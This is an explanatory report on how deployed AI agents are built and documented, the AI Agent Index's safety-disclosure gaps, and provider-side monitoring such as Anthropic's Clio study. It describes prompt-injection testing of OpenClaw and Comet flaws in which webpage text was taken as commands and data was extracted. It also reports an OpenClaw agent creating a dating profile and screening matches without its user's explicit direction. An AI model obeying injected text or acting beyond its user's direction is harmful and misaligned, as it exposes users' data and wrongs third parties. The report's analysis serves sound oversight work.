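# Monitoring the capabilities and risks of deployed AI agents when many parties build them and few document them

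## How AI agents are built, and by whom

An AI agent is a language model with tools and software that let it carry out multi-step tasks by acting on computers or the outside world. It can book a table, change a file or send a payment, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Companies sell agents as assistants, as web browsers and as additions to business software, and since early 2026 large numbers of people have also run free ones on their own machines. An agent's parts usually come from different makers, few of whom publish much about how the finished agent works or how they tested it. This makes it hard for outsiders, such as regulators, customers and the owners of websites that agents visit, to know what the agents in use can do, what they are doing and what harm they cause.

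### The parts, and one request through them

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text or images, produces text, and can do nothing else by itself. The company that trains the model, called the model provider, usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access. Some providers instead publish the model's parameters, and anyone can then download this open-weight model and run it without the provider seeing how it is used. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and determines when it stops. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches the web, edits a file or sends a payment.

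The agent developer combines a model, a harness and tools into an agent. The deployer is the organisation or person who puts the agent to work, and the user is whoever makes the request. The user need not be human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that passes a person's medical question to a second agent with specialist knowledge. The chatbot is then the second agent's user.

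OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own computers, is a convenient example because its code is public. Suppose a user wants a summary of the papers on some topic, a task that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses as an illustration, and types the request into a messaging app such as Telegram. The app sends the request to the gateway, a program on the user's computer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the gateway gathers the chat history, the list of permitted tools and any skills (written instructions for particular jobs), and then calls a model, typically over the internet. The model may reply with an answer, but its first reply is more likely to be a request for a tool, in this case a search for specific words. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The next reply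 may ask to open one of the papers. This loop continues until a reply contains the finished summary and no tool request, and the harness then posts the summary in the chat.

Few of the parties involved see all of this. The model provider receives every prompt and tool result that the harness sends back, but nothing else that happens on the user's computer. The maker of the search tool receives a query, and the websites that hold the papers record a visit. Everything passes through the harness, but who can read it afterwards depends on whether the harness keeps an activity log (the stored record of an agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results) and who holds that log.

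Tools can themselves be complicated. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, advises developers to think of a tool as a function in a programming language that takes parameters and returns an output. A HubSpot tool may combine calls to other services with further calls to a language model.

Most agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, which any agent that supports the standard can use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that 20 supported MCP. Among agents for businesses, the figure is 12 of 13, according to the AI Agent Index website. Even so, companies often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers. The common standard lets an outside developer write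 a tool that works in many agents without the knowledge of those agents' developers.

### What an agent can reach, and how far it acts alone

An agent's tools together set its action space, which is everything they let it do. *LivePI* (2026) set up an OpenClaw installation on a rented server to test its resistance to prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. The installation could run commands, change local files, browse the web, post in Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp groups, read an inbox, send mail to outsiders, and move tokens out of a cryptocurrency wallet. A successful attacker would gain roughly these abilities. The same program with no mail account and no wallet would be much less dangerous.

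An agent's action space can also change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that agents like OpenClaw can install third-party skills from a marketplace or modify their own code. A description of such an agent can be out of date within a day of its installation.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far the developer has designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement. They contrast it with agency, which depends among other things on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but works through sums all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for advice has more agency and less autonomy. Their autonomy scale has five levels, each named after the user's role, and they illustrate all five with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI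 in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summarises on demand and completes lines of code | Full control throughout |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
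| L3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks which literature to pursue and checks its references with the user | Can comment, pause and ask for changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data, and stops only for passwords or a sign-off | Can approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

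On this account, a developer can place the same model, with the same tools, at any of the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale and traces its lineage to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. However, the same number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing criteria, includes a taxonomy in which level 5 means performing all tasks without oversight or control, and it reports that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. Feng's L5 requires only that the user can do no more than watch the agent and switch it off, and products on sale already meet that definition.

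The step from L4 to L5 can also be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues observe that an L4 agent that needs one simple approval before it can earn money has similar risks to an L5 agent that earns the money alone, and they worry about users who approve without reading. Their proposed test of autonomy is less convincing, because it mixes the agent's design with its skill, which the scale is supposed to keep separate. An evaluator would run the agent on test tasks with no user, then with a user who only approves, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent passes a set threshold. The amount of help at that point determines the level. An agent that is built to run alone but is bad at its job would therefore be rated L3 or L2, even though its actual users run it as an L5 agent.

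### Who controls the parts in three products

Staufer and colleagues picked three products as case studies, and control is divided differently in each. The details below date from the end of 2025 unless marked with a later date.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's own | Not established | OpenAI's; selection is automatic |
| Harness | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot, with prompts and triggers from the customer |
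| Tools | Browser and terminal from OpenAI, plus connectors that customers add | Browser actions, plus MCP | HubSpot's, plus tools from outside developers |
| Where it acts | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | The user's own browser | The customer's business records and connected services |
| Usual deployer | The user or an employer | The user or an employer | The customer's business |
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during design, L5 once triggers start it |

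With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI comes closest to controlling every part of an agent. It trains the model, writes the harness and hosts the machine on which the agent works, so it can see nearly everything the agent does. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the interface shows users the agent's reasoning and a trace of its actions, users can pause the agent or take over from it, and steps such as a purchase need their input. OpenAI has also published a system card, which describes how it tested the product and what it found. It does not control the websites the agent visits or any tools that business customers connect through MCP. Staufer and colleagues note that the same chat window serves for plain questions at L1 and actions on the web at L4, and worry that a user may not foresee which one a request will set off.

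Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity makes the browser and the harness, but the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry marks the model as uncertain, so an outsider cannot tell which model provider, if any, receives the prompts. Users can follow the agent's steps in a sidebar and stop them, but the Index's annotators found little opportunity to steer it while it worked. They also never came across a case where it asked for approval, so they could not decide between L4 and L5. Operators of the websites Comet visits have the least information, because its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address and outside accounts report that they carry the same browser label as Chrome, which makes the agent's visit look like a person's.

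HubSpot leaves much of the design of its Breeze agents to customers, who fill in prompt templates and choose what triggers the agents. HubSpot's *Build your AI team* (2025) announced over 20 ready-made agents and assistants, along with a studio and a marketplace where businesses could find and customise them. The agents on HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page do jobs ranging from answering support tickets to researching sales prospects and filling in tenders. PPC Land's *HubSpot agent cuts 350 hours a year for Ignite Reading* reported that by July 2026 customers could describe a job in plain language and have the software select what to run. They could start an agent on a schedule, when a contact's record changed, or when another company's system sent a signal.

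Approval is on by default when a customer creates a Breeze agent, but an agent started by a trigger can run in the background without it. HubSpot's developer pages from February 2026 describe two limits on agents that use custom tools, a feature then in beta. These agents can access customer records only if a tool supplies them, and once started they cannot ask the user for missing information. In Feng's terms, the second limit rules out consultation, even if the customer wants it. Staufer and colleagues describe the deployed agent as a joint product that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully sees, since HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. A third party, OpenAI, supplies the model.

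### Many builders and few models

Thirteen of the 30 agents in the Index are business products that customers use to build their own agents, so each of these entries represents an unknown number of agents. Many more agents exist outside the Index. AIAgentsList.com, a directory consulted for the Index, has more than 600 entries.

Programmers who want to build their own agent can start from one of many ready-made frameworks. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 open-source frameworks that appeared between late 2022 and spring 2025. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI made some, and start-ups and volunteer communities made others. By March 2026, 12,594 people had contributed code to them. The sample leans towards projects that lasted, so the full number of frameworks is higher. A framework's popularity was a poor guide to how many people work on it. AutoGPT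 gained 111,967 stars (a kind of public bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub) in April 2023 alone, but it has fewer than ten contributors per thousand stars, compared with 41 for the steadier LangChain.

Counting the agents themselves is harder still. In *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) tried to count one narrow kind, software that uses language models to do scientific research, and had found 139 public code repositories by June 2026. They warn that this is a count of repositories, which include benchmarks, code libraries and lists of links as well as working agents. They took 83 of the 139 from two existing lists, so the total partly reflects where they looked.

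OpenClaw then made agent-building accessible to people without a company's backing. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first released it under another name in November 2025, and calls it a "playground project" on the blog steipete. By May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars and was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

Stars are weak evidence, for the reason just given. *ASTELD* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that checks in late March 2026 found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach, over 15,000 of them directly open to known attacks that let an intruder run code. But the count is incomplete. OpenClaw, Steinberger's software, is meant to run on the user's own device and accept connections only from that device, so the checks counted only installations that depart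 from this design.

In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation, which OpenAI would continue to support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). Version 2.0 followed at the end of August and changed installation, memory, plugins, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). By then there were many similar harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven in the OpenClaw style on the same coding tasks, with the same prompt template and time limits, so that only the harness varies. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that developers of proprietary agents often borrow ideas, or copy code directly, from influential open-source agents. A person who runs OpenClaw at home is both user and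 deployer, and in part the developer too, because they choose the model, add the tools and hold whatever log there is.

Despite this variety, nearly all the agents in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three companies and the Chinese developers run their own models. Staufer and colleagues consider this dangerous because an outage, price rise or safety lapse at one provider directly affects many products. They also think it makes evaluation easier, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models, although an agent's risks also depend on its tools and autonomy.

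It is uncertain how far the concentration extends beyond the Index, because the finding covers prominent products at the end of 2025, most of them from large companies. OpenClaw can switch between providers through adapters, and Chinese developers have adapted it to work with the DeepSeek models, whose parameters are public. When someone runs such a model on their own hardware, no model provider receives anything.

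### What there is to find out

"Monitoring agents" can mean finding out what an agent can do, what it does in use, or what harm follows, and evidence about one of these is of little use for judging the others. Tests measure what an agent can do. For example, *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on the software review site G2, reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks. This score is useful to a buyer, but only records of real use can show how many businesses have put the agent in front of their customers, with what permissions, and how often it fails there. Harm is a separate question, since an agent may do something nobody asked for and hurt no one, or do exactly as its user asked and injure a third party. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, though definitions differ on whether a near miss counts.

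In a February 2026 case, Jack Luo, a computer science student, said that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating platform, and was screening possible matches without his explicit direction. A test beforehand could have shown that the agent was able to fill in a web form, and a log would have shown that it filled in the one on MoltMatch, but neither would settle whether it had wronged Luo or the people it was screening.

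There are six views on how to monitor deployed AI agents, or on whether monitoring should be the aim. Some people want developers to publish a standard description of each agent's components, tests and safeguards. Others would get information from model providers, because the prompts of many different agents pass through a few companies' servers. Some researchers prefer to measure agents by the traces they leave in public, such as shared code and published tools, which anyone can study without permission. A fourth group wants agents to carry identifiers that websites and other parties can check, and wants deployers to log what the agents do. A fifth would start with harm, collecting incident reports and investigating the causes. The last view is that effort spent on monitoring agents would be better spent on limiting what they can do and protecting the systems they can reach.

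## The case for public documentation of each agent

A buyer choosing between two agents, or a regulator deciding whether either needs attention, wants the same facts about both: which model each one uses, what its tools can reach, when it stops for approval, and what happened when its developer tested it. Few developers publish all of this, and they have no common format for it. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) proposed a format called the agent card and filled in the first cards themselves from public sources. Datasets and AI models already had such documents, but agents did not. A model card, for example, sets out a model's known limitations, safety measures and test results.

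Many agent developers point to the model's documentation instead. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, who led the Index's second edition, objects that behaviour critical to safety also comes from the agent's own planning, tools, memory and policies. A buyer cannot learn from tests of the model whether the finished agent asks before it deletes a file, since that depends on the harness and its settings. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who see only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured. They also accuse developers of a weak form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes high-level safety principles and then chooses which test evidence to release. Asking every developer the same questions would at least make missing answers visible.

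Casper and colleagues expected the cards to help users learn an agent's limits, auditors decide what to test, and policymakers base rules on evidence. The first edition described 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024, with 33 fields of information on each. The researchers found documentation for 47 of the systems and publicly available code for 33. Only 13 had a public safety policy, 5 had any published information about their developers' own safety tests, and 6 had public reports of outside tests. The researchers wrote "None" or "Unknown" wherever they found nothing, which made those entries hard to interpret. They advised later researchers to narrow the task, for instance by including only agents with a high degree of agency or a large expected impact, and the second edition did so.

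### How the researchers compiled the 2025 Index

Staufer and colleagues first used AI research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to list the most significant agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They compared the list with other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese products. They then applied three tests to each candidate, based on its status on 31 December 2025.

An agent had to meet four requirements to pass the agency test. It had to work at autonomy level L2 or above, make at least three tool calls by itself towards a broadly stated goal, be able both to change things on a computer and to choose its own tools, and adapt to tasks beyond a single narrow function.

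An agent passed the impact test if it met any one of three criteria. The first was public interest, which meant 10,000 searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 GitHub stars. The second was that its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The third was that its developer was prominent, such as a member of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) or a company that had signed one of two sets of safety commitments.

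The practicality test required a product to be open to the public, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose. Coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot failed the last requirement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed because it can do other kinds of work by writing code.

Thirty agents passed all three tests. Twelve are chat products, 13 are business products, and 5 work mainly by operating a browser, phone or computer. According to the list on the AI Agent Index website, they come from 22 developers, with five agents from OpenAI and three from Google. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, on subjects from the developer's place of incorporation to the agent's memory.

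The AI Agent Index's short entry on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, explains that Codex can only read files until the user marks a folder as trusted. It can then edit files in that folder, and interrupts the user only when it needs to leave the folder or run something outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it works. The entry also records that OpenAI assessed the risk of cyberattacks, destruction of data and help with weapons of mass destruction, and that an outside firm, Irregular, tested the agent's hacking abilities. Five fields contain only "None found", including those on whether the agent identifies itself to people, how it behaves on the web, and whether OpenAI pays outsiders to report flaws in it.

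The researchers wrote "None found" when they looked and found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. The distinction matters for a field such as third-party testing, because a company may have commissioned a test and kept the report private.

Seven of the researchers annotated the agents. Each handled a group of fields for all 30 agents, to apply the same standard to every product, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields and resolved them by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web for errors, and checked its suggestions by hand. Some flaws remain, such as an annotator's note of uncertainty in the Codex entry under compliance with existing standards.

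Developers had from 12 December 2025 to 11 January 2026 to correct the drafts. Only 23% responded, and four made substantive comments. The email to developers explained what "None found" meant, so a company could have replied with a link to any public document the researchers had missed. The low response rate makes it a little more likely that the missing documents don't exist, although the period included the end-of-year holidays and busy companies may have ignored the message.

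### What they found

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other fields in the Index (about 8%). Developers readily publish what an agent costs and what it connects to, but they publish much less about how they tested it and little about how it identifies itself to people and websites.

Business products had the most gaps, with 69 of 104 safety fields empty (66%), followed by browser agents with 24 of 40 (60%) and chat agents with 42 of 96 (44%). The order of the first two is not reliable. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported 64% for browser agents and 63% for business products, using an earlier version of the data with 198 blanks overall. The sample has only five browser agents, so one field changes their rate by 2.5 percentage points. The rate for chat agents differs by no more than a percentage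 point between the two versions. It is probably lower partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish the most about safety, make 7 of the 12 chat agents.

The rate for business products may also be high partly because they have few built-in protections to describe. Companies such as Zapier and Salesforce offer optional guardrails and leave customers to set them up.

The eight safety fields are more varied than the name suggests:

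| Field | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Guardrails against harmful actions | 9 have none documented |
| Sandboxing | 9 have it documented |
| Types of risk assessed | 7 have system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |
| Internal safety results | 25 disclose none |
| Third-party testing | No information for 23 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 report results |
| Bug bounty or similar scheme for reporting flaws | 18 have one |
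| Known incidents or security concerns | 8 have some |

Two of these fields do not measure openness about safety, because benchmark scores measure capability and a blank under known incidents may mean that none are known. The benchmark field accounts for at most 21 of the 135 blanks and the incident field for at most 22. Without these two fields, at least 92 of the remaining 180 entries, or about half, would still be empty. The gap is therefore smaller than the headline figure suggests, but it remains when both fields are excluded.

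The figure for third-party testing also needs careful interpretation. Staufer and colleagues name three agents with documented outside tests (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information for 23, which leaves four agents that they do not discuss. Some disclosures give too little detail to classify. According to the AI Agent Index, Google says that "external raters" took part in red-teaming its Gemini app (deliberately trying to make it misbehave) but does not name them. HubSpot had a company called PacketLabs try to break into its Breeze product but published neither the method nor the results.

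The best-known conclusion from both editions is that developers publish capability results more readily than safety results. The 2025 figures support this by a modest margin, since developers have published capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five. Most developers publish neither. Developers describe their products far more often than they publish test evidence of any kind. In the first edition, 70% of systems had public documentation and 7.5% had public information on internal safety tests.

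Large AI companies published the most safety information. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had information in one each. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, though Staufer and colleagues say the others may follow safety standards that they don't document publicly.

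### How many agents have their own system card

A system card about the agent itself would go furthest towards meeting Staufer and colleagues' objection to model documents. They list four products with such a card in their main findings (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but only two in their case study of ChatGPT Agent (ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). The documents themselves also support a count of two, but not for the same pair of products.

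ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case of an agent with its own public documentation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a separate document about the product, including its remote browser, its terminal with limited network access and its connections to services such as Google Drive. Codex also has agent-specific documentation, although it was published as a supplement to a model's system card. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how each Codex agent ran in its own cloud container with no internet access, which is a fact about the agent rather than the model.

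The evidence for Claude Code is weaker. Its entry in the Index takes the risks assessed, the internal results and the outside testing from the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The cited sections are relevant because they cover misuse of agents and attacks on tool use, but they belong to a document about the model.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use should not be in the count. It is a model on which other developers build agents, and it is not among the 30 agents on the Index's website. Google titled its document *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) but called it a system card in the announcement, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*. The announcement also describes safety controls that developers can apply, such as a service that assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out. A card for the model cannot show whether a particular developer has turned that service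 on.

Two of the 30 indexed agents therefore have their own card, or three if we generously count Claude Code. This affects another widely repeated figure, which is that four of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. The AI Agent Index gives that figure on its *Further Details* page and names the same four products.

The uncertainty about Claude Code also shows some looseness in the scoring. Annotators were supposed to disregard evaluations of a model alone unless the developer had put them in the context of the agent, yet the entries for Gemini and Claude Code both report tests from model cards. A stricter reading of the instructions would have left more than 135 safety fields empty.

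Even a proper agent card can go out of date quickly. The first Codex card, from May 2025, describes an agent that runs in the cloud, whereas the Index's entry describes a version that runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI issued new cards as the product changed. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), from November, has separate sections on the agent's sandbox and its network access. *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), published a month later, again distinguishes safeguards in the model from safeguards in the product. OpenAI, a company with unusual resources, thus issued at least three cards for one agent in about seven months.

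Companies do not always publish documentation on time, either. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that OpenAI had released its research agent, Deep Research, weeks before the system card, and that Google had released a new flagship model without a card and called the card "forthcoming". People who adopted either product at launch did so without the safety evidence.

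### Published claims and actual behaviour

The Index records what developers publish, without testing whether the agents behave accordingly. The annotators opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but ran no experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. They found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including HubSpot's Breeze. Those products may still have a stop button, and a stop button documented for another product may not work.

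Perplexity's Comet browser shows both the value and the limit of the method. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations specific to Comet, no third-party testing and no benchmark results, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. A cautious buyer could have taken those gaps as a warning, but security researchers discovered the actual flaws by attacking the product in 2025. They showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious webpage as commands, and that a crafted web address could extract data from services connected to it.

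Staufer responds that without proper disclosure, such flaws may be discovered only when someone exploits them. This is persuasive if a duty to publish results would lead companies to run tests they would otherwise skip, but the Index has no evidence on whether it would. Full documentation does not guarantee that an agent will cause no harm. The Index has information in every safety field for Claude Code, and it also lists an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign under the agent's known incidents.

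Disclosure could also become a formality. Casper and colleagues worried that developers would "game" an index through selective or perfunctory statements, which is partly why they chose not to make theirs a scorecard. The second edition still partly works as one, because it names the agents with the most and the fewest safety fields filled. Filled fields across the Index average 14 words, and a company could write that much about its safety testing without having done much testing.

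One remedy is to ask more exact questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) does this for models. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it lists the outside testers, what each examined, and the longest continuous access any of them had, which was between two and three weeks. It also records whether testers could use versions of the model with safety filters or safety training removed. These details let a reader judge whether an outside test was serious. An agent card could cover the same questions and also list the tools and permissions the testers gave the agent.

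### The agents left out

The entry tests favour large companies. A small developer without a billion-dollar valuation or a place in the main industry groups can qualify only through popularity, and agents for a single field, such as law, are ineligible however many people use them. Agents that companies use internally are also missing. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They chose to cover fewer agents in more depth because, they argue, the most widely used agents have the greatest impact. They suggest that language models could help cover more agents in future.

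The results should not be extended to agents outside the Index, because those agents could be documented better or worse than the ones in it. In the first edition, 16 of the 18 academic projects had released their code, compared with 17 of the 49 company products. But a few large companies accounted for most of the systems with published safety testing. Small developers may well be more open about how their agents work but have less to report about safety.

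The 13 business products are harder to document because customers use them to build their own agents. For each product, the annotators recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. The agents customers have built have no cards, and, as with HubSpot's Breeze, neither the maker nor the customer sees enough of the finished agent to write a complete card. Staufer and colleagues call for the companies involved to share more information, but a system in which every deployer documents every agent would be far larger than anything these researchers have attempted.

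### Later editions and other indexes

The 2025 edition is still the newest on the AI Agent Index website, so its information on the market is almost a year old. It does not include OpenClaw, which became popular only in 2026. Anyone can submit a correction through an online form, and the researchers archived their sources, so others can at least check what a developer had published at the time.

Comparing the two editions does not reliably show whether disclosure is improving. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), Staufer said that agents had become much more autonomous over the past year, "but we don't see more information on the safety of these systems". The share of agents with public information on internal safety tests did rise, from 5 of 67 to 5 of 30. But the second sample excludes most academic and specialised systems and leans towards large companies,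 so the share would be expected to rise even if no developer had changed its practices. Only nine fields are unchanged from the first edition. The researchers intend the 2025 data as a baseline for later comparisons, which will work only if the next edition keeps roughly the same questions and inclusion criteria. They doubt that companies will publish the missing information voluntarily, and suggest that structured reporting requirements may be necessary.

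No other index documents agents in the same way. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, collects agents' scores on nine benchmarks, which measure performance but provide little information about safeguards or permissions. Published scores are also hard to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) explains that results for computer-use agents are sensitive to the environment and instructions, so it sets out the prompts and methods behind its scores. Two developers who report results on the same benchmark without these details may have run quite different tests.

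Common tests designed for agents would help, and some are planned for privacy. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reported in October that MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had drafted a list of 25 risks in five domains and a six-stage scheme for grading incidents. MLCommons aims to have benchmarks based on the draft in 2027. Until then, a buyer comparing how well two agents protect private data will have to rely on whatever each developer has chosen to measure.

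## The case for monitoring through the companies that supply the models

A HubSpot customer can build an agent that has no card, no entry in any index and no developer who sees all of it. But OpenAI, which supplies the model, receives the agent's prompts and tool results, and nearly all prominent agents depend in the same way on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The argument for monitoring through providers is that only these few companies can survey thousands of products at once, including those whose makers publish nothing. They also see what people ask agents to do, which a document written before release cannot show.

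Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Clio* why providers had made so little use of this position. Users share private and business information with AI systems, reading messages all day can distress reviewers, competitors could learn from published figures, and no team could read millions of messages a day. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built a system called Clio that uses a model to read the messages. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

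### How a provider studies records that its staff do not read

In Clio, a model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details. Software then converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together, and sorts them into groups. It discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details, and a model then checks the summaries and removes any that still contain such details. Analysts see only the remaining summaries and the counts.

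Suppose several thousand people ask for help chasing unpaid invoices. An analyst would see a group with a title like "draft reminders for overdue invoices" and its share of the sample, but none of the invoices. If only two firms used an agent to negotiate with their landlords, no group for that use would appear.

The method is accurate on simple material, and it is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The method also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed.

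Its accuracy on harder questions is less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the originals. A model that must report a problem in every conversation will report one, even if it is trivial. Some answers can still be checked against other data, such as whether a coding session changed any code.

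### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applied this method to agents from the company's public API, through which other companies' software calls its Claude models, and from its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, a looser definition than the AI Agent Index uses.

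Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude read each call together with the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point, then judged what the call was for, whether there were safeguards, whether a human was involved and whether the action could be undone. According to these labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a need for approval, and 73% had a human involved in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, looked irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer.

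Anthropic describes its figures on human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a transcript as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, a transcript may include a person's message only because the agent is sorting messages. However, 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement that appears in the transcript. Someone at the customer's company may review the agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic can't see it, so the true share could be higher or lower. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee attention, since users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

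The average also doesn't show the difference between simple and complex tasks. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

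Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Most groups were low-risk. The examples with the highest average risk include planting disguised code that steals access keys (6.0), moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Unsupervised cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which many people would consider too low. Claude used its general judgement rather than fixed criteria, and Anthropic advises using the scores only to compare actions with one another.

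The researchers could study Claude Code more closely because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. They measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

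Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so better models cannot fully explain the growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is reasonable evidence about expert programmers at an AI company, but much weaker evidence about an office worker who lets an agent handle email, where mistakes are harder to test for and reverse.

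The study also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that people stop approving each step and start watching instead, and it argues that rules should not require human approval for every action.

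The inference is plausible, but the interruptions are poor evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help or changed their minds about what they wanted. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in rules that let agents run with fewer pauses.

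Claude's pauses to ask for clarification are another check on what the agent does. On the most complex tasks, Claude paused more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Why counting calls can mislead

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample. The Decoder reported the study under a headline claiming that agents "barely exist anywhere else". A sample of calls cannot support that claim, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one coding agent makes 200 calls in a day, while twenty email agents make 5 calls each:

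| | Agents | Calls | Share of calls | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 200 | 67% | 5% |
| Email | 20 | 100 | 33% | 95% |

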